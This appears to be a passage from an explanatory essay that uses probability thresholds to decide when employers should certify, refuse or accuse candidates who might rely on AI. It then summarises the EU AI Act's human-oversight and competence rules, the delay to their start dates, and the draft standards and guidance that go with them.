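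The company has no grounds to accuse the applicant either. Even if it assumed that everyone without the skill had cheated and that nobody else had, the probability that this applicant cheated would be only 30%. The same formula applies to accusations, with a false accusation as the wrong yes. If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as missing a cheat, the company needs 99% confidence, so the applicant can be well short of a certificate and even further from a finding of misconduct.

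A supervised test can provide enough evidence. To raise the probability from 70% to the 90% threshold, the applicant needs a result that skilled people get about 3.9 times as often as unskilled ones. On the 50-question test described earlier, with a pass mark of 40, skilled candidates are about 62 times as likely to pass as weaker ones, so a pass raises the probability to 99%. If candidates took the test at home and 30% of the weaker ones forwarded every question to an AI, a pass would raise it only to 88%, just below the threshold.

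### The price honest people pay

In the example, 70 of every 100 people refused on their work record alone have the skill. Refusing them places a heavy burden on them for problems they did not cause, and the company can justify it only if it also offers them a fair way to prove their skill. With the supervised test, fewer than one of those 70 would fail, and about one in every 200 applicants would pass without having the skill.

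By the same arithmetic, testing reduces the expected cost of mistakes from 70 units per 100 applicants to about 5. If a false refusal costs $1,000, the test is worth up to about $650 per person. For a low-stakes job whose threshold is 67%, the 70% prior is already high enough that the company could hire people without testing them.

The test can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to the job. Some live far from a test centre, perform badly when watched, or depend on software that reads text aloud or translates it. An employer can permit tools that do not supply the judgement, and can offer a second attempt. A second attempt also gives unskilled people another chance to pass, so it isn't always worthwhile. If nerves or illness made 10% of skilled candidates fail each attempt, and their two results were independent, allowing a retake would lower the expected cost per 100 applicants from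 about 11 units to about 9. If only the original 0.9% failed, a retake would raise it from about 5 units to about 9.

People may also object to being watched. A supervised test involves surveillance, but it lasts only hours and everyone knows when it ends. An employer who relied on catching cheats would have more reason to record keystrokes and put cameras in people's homes for as long as they held the job. Employers would still have some reason to do this with certificates, since people can forward their work after they pass, but supervising a sample of the real work would be less intrusive than constant monitoring.

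Taking a certificate away from someone who already has the job needs stronger grounds than refusing one to a newcomer. The person loses an income they were counting on, so C₂ is higher and the employer should accept a lower probability that they are skilled. If the employer tells others that the person failed because they had been using AI, it should have to prove that accusation.

The hardest objection to answer is that the employer decides how much each kind of mistake counts. A rejected candidate loses the work, while the employer can often find someone else. An employer who counted only a tenth of the candidate's loss would set the threshold in the example at about 99% instead of 90%. An employer could also ignore some of the harm that a bad overseer does to patients or customers, which would lower the threshold. This is a good argument for letting someone other than the employer set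 the standard when the stakes are high.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, called providers, to make human oversight possible. The Act classifies some systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine as high-risk. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

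Article 26, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources for this purpose. The text does not specify how anyone should demonstrate competence, or whether competence means unaided skill or assisted performance. Since overseers must be able to detect anomalies, the law seems to require at least some ability to notice when the system is wrong.

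Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The wording on competence is the same in the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

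The same regulation weakened the Act's broader duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies. AI literacy also differs from the skill at issue here, since a person can understand how chatbots fail without being able to spot a dangerous dose.

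The Act comes closest to requiring that human checkers' errors be independent in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. But the second person adds little if both take their answers from the same AI.

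European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the English version of the draft from the German standards institute DIN, has a section on testing for automation bias and another on training material for overseers. Its only heading on competency requirements concerns people who manually review biometric identifications. DIN took comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a separate international draft. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) shows that standards bodies can write competence requirements for people, but it covers a different occupation.

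National and EU guidance is also provisional. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until the standards are ready. In May 2026, the Commission consulted on how to decide which systems are high-risk and planned further guidelines on how to comply with the duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

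Even clear standards would leave gaps. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that the duty to make people aware of this bias will be hard to enforce. Article 26 probably would not cover the physician in the opening example, because grading answers for a model's developer is not overseeing a high-risk system in use.

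*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A hospital could satisfy a checklist with a doctor's diploma and AI course certificate, even if the doctor approved every AI output without reading it. In an experiment, the hospital would have to plant errors in the outputs and count how many the doctor caught.
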